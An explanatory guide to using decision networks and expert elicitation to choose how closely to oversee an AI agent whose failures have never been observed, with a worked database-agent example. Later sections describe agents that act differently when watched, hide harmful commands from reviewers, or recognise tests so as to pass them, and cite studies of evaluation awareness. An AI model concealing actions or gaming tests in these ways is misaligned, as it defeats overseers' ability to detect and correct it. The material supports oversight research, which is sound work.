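# Decision models for AI oversight when failures are rare and unobserved

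## What is a decision network, and when is a failure rare or unobserved?

A decision network is a diagram of choices, uncertain events and losses, with numbers that let a person calculate which choice has the lowest expected loss. Most researchers call it an influence diagram. People who oversee an AI system can use one to decide how closely to watch the system and whether to run it at all. A failure here is an action by the system that would cause severe harm if nobody stopped it. Overseers often have to decide before anyone has seen the failure they fear. With no failures to count, experts have to estimate many of the numbers in the diagram.

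### Nodes, arrows and tables

*Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 2013) introduces the notation with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. A rectangle stands for the choice to take the umbrella or leave it. Ovals stand for the uncertain events, which are the weather and the forecast. A rounded rectangle stands for the value of the result, which can also be a cost. Analysts call these shapes nodes.

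The meaning of an arrow depends on the node it points to. An arrow into an uncertain event means that the event's probability may depend on the node the arrow comes from, as the forecast depends on the weather. An arrow into the cost comes from something the cost depends on, here both the weather and the umbrella. An arrow into the choice comes from something the person will know before choosing. The person will know the forecast by then but not the weather, so only the forecast has an arrow to the umbrella.

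Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, works through a slightly larger example. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake once set it off, and then hears a radio report of an earthquake. In the diagram, burglary and earthquake both have arrows to the alarm, and the alarm has an arrow to the neighbour's call. There is no arrow from burglary to the call, so Holmes is assuming that once he knows whether the alarm rang, the burglary has no further bearing on whether the neighbour phones. If the neighbour might also see the burglar at the window, the diagram needs that arrow. Heckerman argues that people make such judgements much more easily than they assign probabilities to events, which is why analysts draw the diagram first and fill in the probabilities afterwards. The arrows need not run from cause to effect.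 Heckerman reverses the arrow between earthquake and newscast, recalculates the probabilities, and gets a diagram with the same content.

Each oval has a conditional probability table. It lists the probabilities for the event, with one row for each combination of outcomes of the things the event depends on. The alarm depends on two yes-or-no events, so its table has four rows.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability that the alarm sounds |
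|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.0003 |
| yes | no | 0.6 |
| no | yes | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 0.8 |

An event with no arrows pointing to it needs only one probability. Holmes, for example, gives a burglary a probability of 0.003 and an earthquake 0.001. Each yes-or-no influence on an event doubles the number of rows in its probability table, so an event with ten such influences needs 1,024 rows.

### How the network yields a choice

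To solve the network, we calculate a total for each choice by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. We then pick the choice with the lowest total.

Expected loss of a choice = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the choice and what is known) × (loss from the outcome)

Some invented numbers for the umbrella: carrying it costs 2 units of nuisance, getting wet costs 10, and the probability of rain is 0.3. Leaving it at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and taking it costs 2 for certain, so the person should take it. A forecast can change this. To use one, the person needs Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E (the prior) into its probability afterwards (the posterior):

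P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the forecaster predicts rain on 80 per cent of the days that turn out wet and on 20 per cent of the days that stay dry. A dry forecast lowers the probability of rain from 0.3 to about 0.10, and leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of about 1. A wet forecast raises the probability to 0.63, and the expected loss from leaving the umbrella is 6.3. The solution is a policy, which specifies one choice for each thing the person might learn. In this case, the person takes the umbrella if the forecast is wet and leaves it if the forecast is dry.

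The lack of a report is weak evidence that a rare event did not happen if the source often misses such events. Holmes believes that the radio would report an earthquake with probability 0.2 if there had been one, and with probability 0.00002 if there had not. Heckerman calculates that hearing a report raises the probability of an earthquake from 0.001 to 0.91. Hearing none lowers it only to 0.0008, because Holmes expects the radio to miss four earthquakes in five.

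Heckerman grants that people seldom face a long series of identical choices, and justifies using an average for a single decision with an argument that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They set out five conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if they had put a number on each outcome and picked the option with the best average. For severe harms, the condition that matters most is continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C must be as good to them as having B for certain. An overseer who would accept no chance of catastrophe, however small, in return for any ordinary gain breaks this condition, so choosing by the best average does not fit their preferences. An overseer who accepts the condition still has to state losses that measure how bad the outcomes are to the people deciding, and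 these need not be proportional to money.

### Where the method came from, and its relatives

Decision networks grew out of decision analysis, the practice of working through real choices with explicit probabilities and preferences. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, credits Ronald Howard and James Matheson with introducing them in the late 1970s, but analysts seem to have used them earlier. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts drew them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of the Defense Intelligence Agency's information. The older tool, a decision tree, has a separate branch for every sequence of choices and events, and the Gulf model had too many sequences for that. The founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), circulated as a technical report from 1981 but did not appear in a journal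 until 2005. It starts from the complaint that mathematical descriptions are a poor way to communicate with most people.

Computer scientists mostly built on a related model, the Bayesian network, which represents uncertain events but not choices or costs. In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, Pearl (2005) attributes this to the original influence diagram's lack of formal foundations, such as an explicit treatment of independence and efficient methods of calculation. A Bayesian network can show how probable a failure is, but comparing that probability with the cost of preventing the failure requires a decision network.

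Safety engineers have two older diagrams, the fault tree and the event tree. A fault tree starts from a system failure and works backwards, through AND and OR connectors, to the equipment faults and operator errors that could cause it (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Fault tree*, 2021). An event tree starts from an event that challenges the plant and works forwards, branching on whether each safety system succeeds or fails, until each sequence ends in safe recovery or core damage (NRC, *Event tree*).

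*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) shows that any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network. Its example is an industrial controller with three duplicate channels, a device that takes a majority vote among them, and two power supplies. An AND connector becomes a conditional probability table containing only zeros and ones, so the controller is certain to fail if both supplies fail. The network also allows probabilities between zero and one. Portinale and Bobbio add a spare supply that is shared with other systems and free 30 per cent of the time, so losing both main supplies brings the controller down with probability 0.7. They also calculate backwards from a failure to its possible causes. After 400,000 hours, the voting device has a 0.026 probability of being faulty, which rises to 0.118 if the whole controller is known to have failed.

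Engineers extend a fault tree downwards until they reach parts whose failure rates they have data for. An overseer worried about an action that an AI system has never taken has no such data. The closest precedent for approaching this problem is the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*. Conventional analyses had specified enough redundancy in a reactor's safety features and then did not consider their total failure. The study's analysts treated every failure as possible and gave each one a probability.

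### Oversight as a set of choices

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervention. Overseers watch how the system operates and what it produces, and they step in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for action. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs are available and the overseers notice and correctly interpret them. Intervention requires people with the authority and skill to act, and an action that is workable at that moment. In the paper's hospital example, interventions range from a radiologist overriding a single AI reading to a clinical lead suspending the tool for certain conditions.

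The meaning of "oversight" varies. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for review afterwards and for governance. That distinction is useful for writing regulations, but in a decision network "oversight" has to cover both, because a single decision node may have to include options of both kinds.

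For an AI system that acts on its own, the main options are to sample its logs, review every consequential action before it takes effect, restrict what the system may do, hold back its release, or shut it down. These options affect different parts of the calculation. Sampling logs mostly finds failures after they happen, so it helps more with later decisions than with preventing current harm. Reviewing every consequential action raises the catch probability, the probability that overseers notice and stop a failure, given that one occurs. If overseers would notice nine failures in ten but could stop only half of those they noticed, the catch probability is 0.45. Restrictions make some failures impossible and others less damaging. Holding a system back or shutting it down removes nearly all of its risk but also its benefits, and the cost node should include those lost benefits too.

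### Four meanings of "no failure data"

Whether a failure counts as rare depends on the length of the record. If it occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a record of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. But an incident file can also be empty for other reasons, and overseers need to know which reason applies because the remedies differ.

If the failure has never happened, the record is accurate. The overseers would learn more from a longer one, but for a very rare failure they might wait years. Meanwhile, they can study near misses, which are events that went partway to severe harm, and ask experts how a complete failure would happen.

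A failure may have happened without anyone noticing. Another year of the same monitoring will not help much, because it will miss the same failures. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit can identify what happened, and that human reviewers also miss mistakes. In this case, overseers have to measure how well the monitoring works, for instance by planting known failures and counting how many the reviewers find. They can also search the old logs again with better tools.

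Sometimes people have seen a failure only in tests. Suppose testers set up 100 situations designed to elicit a harmful action, and the system takes that action in five. The testers can now estimate the failure rate in such situations, but they still do not know how often these situations arise in ordinary use or whether the system behaves the same way there. More tests of the same design will not answer either question; they need evidence about how the tests relate to deployment.

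Overseers may have counts of the failure from an earlier system that is no longer running. Heckerman describes a similar problem in building expert systems, where published frequencies often go unused because the studies defined their categories differently. The problem recurs with AI because retraining, one of the interventions that Gaube and colleagues list, produces a different system from the one the counts came from. The overseers have to judge which differences between the systems matter for this failure and give the old counts partial weight.

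### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

In all four situations, the numbers depend partly on judgement. Decision analysts can accept this because they interpret a probability as a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows, and treat observed frequencies as one source of such beliefs. Heckerman's program for diagnosing lymph-node disease contained more than 75,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million. He took them from an expert because measuring a large share of them would have taken far too much time and money.

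A degree of belief can mix two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot say how the next toss will land. This is chance variation, and studying the coin will not reduce it. If the coin might be weighted, they also lack knowledge of its bias, and a few hundred tosses would supply most of that knowledge. Engineers call chance variation "aleatory" uncertainty and lack of knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty. In the NRC's guidance on risk-informed decisions, a probabilistic risk model describes the chance variation in events, and doubt about whether the model has the right failure rates is separate.

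An expert who puts a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 tasks is usually unsure what the rate is, rather than claiming that it varies from day to day. The rate may well be steady. Suppose the expert thinks the two ends of the range are equally likely and rules out everything between them. For a decision about a single task, only the average matters. It is about 1 in 2,000, which is half the higher rate and fifty times the lower one, and nearly all of it comes from the higher rate.

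The average failure rate is no longer enough when there are many tasks. If the rate were known to be 1 in 2,000, the chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure would be less than 1 per cent. Under the expert's actual beliefs, the chance is about 45 per cent, because the true rate may be the lower one, which would make a clean run likely. An overseer who had written down only the average would see a clean run of that length as a fluke, when it is strong evidence for the lower rate.

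## How is an oversight decision turned into a network?

An analyst usually builds the network with the decision maker and experts on the system. They agree on the choice, the events, the arrows, what the decision maker will know and how bad each outcome would be, then review the diagram before anyone estimates a probability. Groups rarely finish this in one pass. In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues worked with an assessor who examines nuclear plants' safety software for the authorities. They repeatedly had to revise earlier stages while working on later ones.

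Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its customer database for one quarter. The agent could destroy or leak the records, though nobody has seen it do so. The example is small enough to calculate by hand, and all its numbers are invented.

### The choice and who makes it

A decision node represents a choice, so a question like "Is the agent safe?" can't serve as one. The node must specify a list of options, a period, and a person with the authority to take any of the options. Here the company's head of operations decides before the quarter starts. She can order routine monitoring, in which staff sample the agent's logs; order full review, in which staff approve every consequential action before it takes effect; or hold the agent back for the quarter.

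Several people may oversee the same system, each with different options. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. In their hospital example, the radiologist acts on single outputs, a system designer watches for drift over many cases and retrains the system, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. A network drawn for the designer will not help the radiologist much, since the radiologist cannot retrain the system. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) describes an influence diagram for a medical test still in development. The paper names the test's funder or developer as the decision maker, so the decision node is the use of the test.

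### Events that two people would judge alike

Decision analysts check definitions with the clarity test. A definition passes if a clairvoyant, who can see the past, present and future, could say what happened without first asking what the words meant. "It will rain at Stanford next Monday" fails. Heckerman's clearer version is that most of the people in the campus coffee house at 9pm that day who are willing to vote will say that it rained somewhere on campus between sunrise and sunset. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) do the same for "cardiovascular status", which could mean blood pressure or the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain. They suggest using the average diameter of the major coronary arteries, as an X-ray would show it one year from now.

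"The agent misbehaves" also fails the test. The company could instead write: "During the quarter, the agent issues at least one command, outside its written permissions, that would destroy or disclose customer records if nobody stopped it." Because of the words "if nobody stopped it," a command that a reviewer blocks still counts as a failure, and the failure and the catch remain separate events. An expert who assumed that blocked commands did not count would give a lower probability of failure, and the network would then count the reviewers' effect twice, once in that probability and again in the catch probability.

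Failure is more likely if the agent has a dangerous tendency, which we can call D. A tendency is harder to define than an action. One way to define D is by a trial in which the agent gets 1,000 realistic tasks that it believes are ordinary work and could finish sooner by breaking its permissions. The agent has D if it would break them in at least 50 of the tasks. Nobody at the company can run this trial perfectly, but the clairvoyant would know the result.

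The states of an event also need definitions. Fenton and colleagues rated a software specification on a five-step scale from "awful" to "wonderful". They acknowledge that the scale mixes whether the specification has safety problems with how clearly the document lets an assessor see that. But they used separate nodes for how well the manufacturer checked its system, which the assessor cannot observe, and how good the checking looks in the manufacturer's reports, which almost always look reasonably good. An AI overseer likewise needs to separate what an agent tends to do from what its developer's tests found.

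In the clinical-test project, the analysts stopped adding variables when the remaining ones were too vague to pass the clarity test. Stopping there leaves them out of the calculation, but they may still affect the outcome, so the analyst should list them next to the diagram.

### Causes and safeguards

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for groups with no experience of such networks. Each person drafts a diagram alone and sees the others' drafts only after submitting their own. The group then discusses the drafts anonymously with a moderator, so that the most opinionated member does not decide the structure. The paper advises starting with a few nodes around the event of interest and adding a few more in each round.

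For the database agent, the event of interest is an uncaught failure. Whether a failure occurs depends on D, and the probability of catching it depends on the head's choice. The cost depends on that choice and on whether a failure goes uncaught.

A method from safety engineering called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) helps the group look for causes more systematically. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a control loop and examine each part, including the controller, its picture of the process, the sensors, the means of acting and the delays. For the database agent, this could reveal that a log omits some commands or that a stop order arrives after the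 deletion. STPA can find accidents in which every component works as intended, which a search for broken parts would miss, but it does not supply probabilities.

Experts will still leave causes out, and they are bad at noticing it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, some with whole branches missing. People barely raised their estimates for "all other problems" to compensate, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake. People also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. In a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject did better but still did not correct fully for the omissions. A group's judgment that its own diagram is complete is therefore weak evidence that it is. Having someone draw a second diagram without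 seeing the first is a better check.

### What is known, and what it costs

If the head of operations has the result of a safety test before the quarter starts, the result gets an arrow to her choice, like the forecast in the umbrella example. D, like the weather, has no arrow to her choice. If the test result arrives a month into the quarter, it can only have an arrow to a later choice. Heckerman and Shachter add the general rule that nobody can observe something their choice affects before making that choice. Whether the staff catch a failure depends on what she orders, so it can never be an input to that order.

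Costs are measured in units, where one unit is the price of full review for one quarter. Holding the agent back costs 5 units in lost work, and an uncaught failure costs 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, routine monitoring and caught failures cost nothing. The head can check the figure of 1,000 by considering what it implies, which is that she would pay for full review whenever it lowered the chance of an uncaught failure by more than 0.1 percentage points. If that seems too much or too little to her, the figure is wrong. The figure also depends on whose losses count. A company might include only its own fines and repairs, while a regulator would add the harm to customers.

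### Reviewing the drawing

Most of a diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows, but experts naturally read the ones that are drawn. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) recommends turning the missing arrows into questions about relevance: if you already knew Z, would learning Y help you predict X? The diagram for the database agent has at least three missing arrows to ask about.

- If you knew whether the agent has D, would the test result tell you anything more about whether it will fail? The drawing assumes not.
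- Does the level of oversight change how likely the agent is to attempt a harmful command? The drawing assumes not.
- Is a failure harder to catch if it comes from an agent with D? The drawing assumes not, and an expert might well object, since such an agent may hide what it is doing.

Each objection adds an arrow to the diagram and more probabilities to estimate. Dealing with objections now takes less work than doing so after the experts have filled in the tables for the wrong diagram.

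### The calculation

The group now puts numbers on the drawing.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that the agent has D | 0.02 |
| Probability of failure if it has D | 0.10 |
| Probability of failure if it does not | 0.0005 |
| Catch probability under routine monitoring | 0.3 |
| Catch probability under full review | 0.8 |
| Cost of an uncaught failure | 1,000 |
| Cost of full review | 1 |
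| Cost of holding the agent back | 5 |

The probability of failure is the sum of two pathways:

P(failure) = 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.0005 = 0.00249

About four-fifths of this comes from the small chance that the agent has D. The expected losses follow.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | 0.00249 × 0.7 × 1,000 | 1.743 |
| Full review | 1 + 0.00249 × 0.2 × 1,000 | 1.498 |
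| Hold back | 5 | 5 |

Full review has the lowest expected loss, but only by about a quarter of a unit. If p is the probability of failure, the expected loss is 700p for routine monitoring, 1 + 200p for full review, and 5 for holding back. The break-even probabilities, where two choices have the same expected loss, are 0.002 for routine monitoring and full review, and 0.02 for full review and holding back. So the head should choose routine monitoring if p is below 0.002, full review if p is between 0.002 and 0.02, and holding back if p is above 0.02.

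These two numbers make the experts' job easier. Full review is the best choice whether p is 0.004 or 0.015, so the experts don't have to agree on which is right. They need to be careful near 0.002, which is close to the estimate of 0.00249.

### What a test is worth

The company could test the agent for D before the quarter. Suppose the test flags an agent with D with probability 0.7 and gives a false alarm for an agent without D with probability 0.05. The chance of a flag is 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.063. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the probability of D from 0.02 to 0.014 / 0.063, or about 0.22. More than three-quarters of flagged agents would still lack D, because so few agents have it. But the probability of failure rises to 0.0226, just above the upper break-even point, so the head should hold the agent back. Without a flag, the probability of D falls to 0.0064 and the probability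 of failure to 0.00114. Routine monitoring is then enough, with an expected loss of 0.796.

Expected loss with the test = 0.063 × 5 + 0.937 × 0.796 = 1.061

Without the test, the best choice had an expected loss of 1.498 units. Seeing the test result before choosing lowers the head's expected loss by 0.437 units, which is the test's value of information. She should run the test if doing so adds less than 0.437 units of loss. The test has value only because its result could change her choice, so if she would order full review whatever the result, it would have no value for this decision, however accurate it was.

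If the head could learn for certain whether the agent has D, she would hold the agent back in the 2 per cent of cases where it does and use routine monitoring in the rest, where the expected loss is 0.35. Her expected loss would then be 0.443 overall, so a perfect test for D is worth 1.055, and no other test for D can be worth more.

### Why the probability of failure is not enough

Many oversight systems step in whenever the estimated probability of failure passes a threshold. But two situations can be equally likely to end badly and still need different responses, because stepping in helps in only one of them. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost by ignoring this difference. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an AI agent carries out tasks. Ordinary logs record only what happened after the option that was taken, so they replayed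 each run up to a chosen moment and tried every option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting.

When the failure score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent of moments and quitting was best in 48 per cent, so an overseer who saw only the score could not have told which to choose. Zhang and colleagues then changed what the monitor learned to predict, but kept the same inputs and training method. When it predicted how well a handover would turn out instead of whether the agent would fail, the regret (the average shortfall from the best option) dropped from 0.51 to 0.09.

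More accurate probabilities would not have closed that gap. Zhang and colleagues rescaled a confidence score, which cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret did not change. Rescaling keeps the situations in the same order, so the hopeless cases stay mixed with the ones an expert could rescue.

The advantage also held when a stronger model, GPT-5.4, took over instead of an ideal expert. On 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of intervening handed over 35 per cent of the time and succeeded on 45 per cent of tasks, while one triggered by failure scores handed over 48 per cent of the time and succeeded on 37 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from quitting at better moments rather than from better handovers, and the experiment does not separate the two. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks where the only intervention was to have the same model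 check its own answer. This fits the argument, since choosing when to intervene matters less when the intervention is weak.

In a decision network, the effect of intervening goes into the tables that depend on the choice. For the database agent, the choice affects the probability of catching a failure. With the probability of failure fixed at 0.00249, full review is better than routine monitoring only if it catches at least 70 per cent of failures. Suppose the expert who worried about concealment is right, and full review catches only half of the failures by an agent with D. The expected loss of full review then rises to 2.098, even though the probability of failure is unchanged. Routine monitoring becomes the better choice if its catch probability stays at 0.3.

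Old records can mislead. Heckerman and Shachter point out that if some gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, smokers would have more lung cancer, yet taking up smoking would not raise anyone's risk. A company that gives full review to its riskiest agents will likewise find more failures in its records for agents under full review. The head instead needs the probability of an uncaught failure if she orders full review for this particular agent.

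### How much detail to draw

The group could have left out D and asked one expert for the probability of failure. It could also have split a failure into ten steps, from finding the credentials to deleting the backups. Narrow events are easier to think about, and two experts are more likely to have the same situation in mind. Each step can also have its own evidence, and when the experts disagree, the analyst can see which step they disagree about.

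People's direct answers to a broad question often conflict with their answers to narrower ones. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked 96 people whether certain public figures would act within 30 days, for example whether Theresa May would call an election. The participants also estimated the action's chance of success and the lowest chance at which the person would go ahead. The person will probably act if the first estimate is higher than the second. Nearly 64 per cent of participants gave a direct answer that conflicted with their narrower answers on at least one of three questions. Few of the conflicts disappeared when participants answered the direct question again at the end. A conflict does not show which answer is wrong, but an analyst has to ask both kinds of question to find it.

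A more detailed network needs more numbers, including some for how its parts depend on each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that five uncertain inputs have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten inputs have forty-five. Most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent. This is seldom realistic because a system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the chance of completing both is 0.01. If a system that manages the first step also manages the second 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.06.

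A node's probability table also grows with the number of nodes it depends on. One node in the nuclear network depended on five others, so its table needed 810 entries. Fenton and colleagues considered adding intermediate nodes to split it into smaller tables, but the assessor preferred the original structure. When they published, they had not completed the table to the assessor's satisfaction. Jackson and colleagues warn that with so little evidence behind each entry, a detailed model can look more accurate than it is.

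A detailed drawing also draws attention to the pathways it shows and away from those it omits. A model that covers only some of the ways to fail will tend to give a lower bound on the risk, provided the estimates for those pathways are not too high. In the database example, if the group had drawn only the pathway through D, the probability of failure would have been 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, exactly the point at which routine monitoring and full review tie. The row for agents without D has a probability of only 0.0005, but including it raises the total above that point and favors full review. A row or node for "other causes" is therefore worth including in any such network, though the fault-tree experiments suggest that people will set its probability too low.

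A reasonable rule is to split an event only when its parts have different evidence or different safeguards, and when the split could change the choice. Heckerman describes a similar rule for variables, in which the analyst varies each one across its possible values, fixes those that hardly affect the result, and continues modelling only the others.

### Loops

Oversight has many feedback loops. For example, reviewers find a problem, the developers retrain the agent, the agent's tendencies change, and the company relaxes its reviews because it sees fewer problems. If the diagram had one node for the review and one for the tendency, arrows would run in both directions between them. A decision network cannot contain such a loop, because each table gives the probabilities of an event given the outcomes of the events before it, and a loop has no first event. Without loops, the tables always combine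 into one consistent set of probabilities for everything in the diagram.

The usual fix is to draw a copy of each node for each period, so that every arrow points forward in time. For example, the review in the first quarter has an arrow to the agent's tendency in the second. That tendency affects what the reviewers find in the second quarter, and their findings affect the choice for the third.

This requires more numbers. The table for D in the second quarter needs six rows, one for each combination of D's two earlier states and the three earlier choices, where the original needed a single probability. The policy grows faster. If the head remembers every earlier choice and test result, there are 216 possible histories by the fourth quarter, and the policy has to cover each of them with and without a new flag. Jackson and colleagues mention two alternatives: keep the model static and replace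 it often, or simulate the parties as they react to one another. For a decision about a single quarter, a static network that the company rebuilds each quarter is probably good enough, as long as nothing important changes during that time.

### An agent that behaves differently when watched

The drawing has no arrow from the head's choice to the failure, so it assumes that the agent behaves the same under full review as under routine monitoring. But an agent that can tell the difference might attempt fewer harmful commands under full review, or wait until nobody is checking. The fix is to add the arrow and ask for separate failure probabilities under each kind of oversight. A quarter with no failures found under full review would then be weaker evidence about what the agent would do under routine monitoring.

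Tests have the same problem. The usual fix is to add a node for "recognises the test", with an arrow to the test result. Suppose an agent with D recognises the company's test half the time and, when it does, behaves well enough that the test flags it no more often than a harmless agent. The chance that the test flags an agent with D falls from 0.7 to 0.375. A flag now raises the probability of failure only to 0.0137, so the best choice after a flag is full review instead of holding back. Without a flag, the probability falls only to 0.0018. The value of the test drops from 0.437 to 0.086. If the agent recognises the test more than about 63 per cent of the time, the head should order full review whatever the result, so the test has no value to her.

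That recognition rate is hard to observe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11 per cent. An overseer who counted only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. Asking afterwards can also mislead, because the question may prompt a recognition that was absent during the task.

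Researchers have tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but the difference may only reflect the prompts' format. Donnelly and colleagues set a harder problem by training a model to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while keeping the recognition out of its written reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably detect the recognition from the model's internal activity before the sign appeared.

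Besides the recognition rate, the network needs an estimate of how the agent behaves once it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open models could tell test transcripts from real ones better than chance. In a related experiment with 35 models, telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered their compliance with harmful requests by about 5 percentage points on average, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it by about 6. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model. The measures of awareness were mostly unrelated to one another. An analyst who adds the node should therefore ask the experts separately how often this agent recognises this test and how its behaviour changes when it does.

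## How are probabilities drawn from experts?

The database example needs five probabilities about the agent and its reviewers, and the company has no failures from which to estimate them. If the head of operations simply asked whoever knows the agent best, the answers would depend on whom she asked, which question came first and even which numbers were listed on the form. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts, and most of its steps are meant to reduce these effects.

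### Preparing the experts

Age, experience, publications and peer recommendation are all poor guides to who will judge well, according to Hemming, Burgman and colleagues in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Past performance on similar questions is a better guide, but organisers rarely have records of it. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise recruiting people who understand the questions and have varied backgrounds, and aiming for 10 to 20, although groups improve little beyond 6 to 12. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, prefers four to eight for a meeting in person. He would leave out anyone who will defer to another participant, and would ask an eminent expert with fixed views to submit those views in writing.

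For the database agent, the group might include an engineer who built it, a database administrator, a security tester and someone who has read the logs of earlier agents. The engineer may want a low estimate. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) suggests explaining that the analyst wants an honest assessment, not a promise. That may not be enough if the engineer's launch depends on the answer. The engineer can then supply evidence and leave the probabilities to others.

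Experts then practise on questions whose answers the analyst can check. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried to elicit probabilities remotely, it emailed experts detailed instructions instead of training them in person. According to O'Hagan, the experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions.

The experts should also work from the same evidence, because people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, such as a recent incident or their own research. O'Hagan recommends a dossier that the experts help to compile and review before they estimate anything. Hemming and colleagues would withhold background material until after a first round of estimates, since experts may anchor on any figure in it, even an irrelevant one. When nobody has seen a failure, each expert probably knows only a small part of the relevant evidence, which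 favours an early dossier. The analyst can reduce anchoring by removing from it other people's estimates of the probability in question.

### Asking, recording and checking

Each row of a probability table needs its own question, with the condition stated first: "Suppose the agent has D. How likely is a failure this quarter?" The next question starts "Suppose the agent does not have D." The same sheet gives the agreed definitions of D and a failure. This is slow work, and Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face elicitation. Renooij advises keeping each session under an hour.

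The order of the questions also affects the answers. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses about the number of Muslims in England and Wales in the 2011 census. About 90 people gave the probability that the number exceeded 8 million, then the probability that it exceeded 2 million. Another 90 or so answered in the opposite order. On average, those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities for both questions. The head should therefore not tell the experts her break-even probability of 0.002 until they have answered.

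Most procedures ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values first, so that they think about the extremes before settling on a best guess. These ranges are less precise than they look. In another of O'Hagan's exercises, people chose an upper limit for the length of a taxi journey to Heathrow. The average was about 90 minutes whether they were asked for a time they were 95 per cent confident or "almost sure" of beating.

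The analyst writes down the reason for each number, because two experts who both say 0.001 on the basis of the same test report have supplied only one piece of evidence. A result is also hard to defend without recorded reasons, as O'Hagan admits about a workshop he ran for the UK health department on long-term illness among people over 85. The group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4 per cent in the illness rate, although only one of the five experts had individually put the probability below 0.25. The record omits the group's reasons for choosing 0.2.

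Some checks on experts' answers need no outside data. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1. An expert who expects D to make failure likelier should give a higher number in the row with D, and Renooij suggests showing experts the rows together so they can check such patterns. The analyst can also show experts what their answers imply. In the database example, the numbers imply one failure in about 400 such quarters, and an expert who finds that absurd should revise at least one of them.

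### IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the questions and answers them privately. The experts then see one another's answers under code names and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, but does not seek agreement. Each expert then gives a second estimate privately, and the analyst averages the second estimates.

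In IDEA, an expert estimates a quantity, such as the number of permission breaches in 10,000 tasks, by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. The analyst then rescales all the ranges to a common confidence level, often 80 per cent. If an expert gives a range of 2 to 10 breaches, a best guess of 4 and 60 per cent confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives a new range of 1.3 to 12. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

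In their worked example, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one gave an estimate of 0.50 or below, but the exception was high enough to raise the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14.

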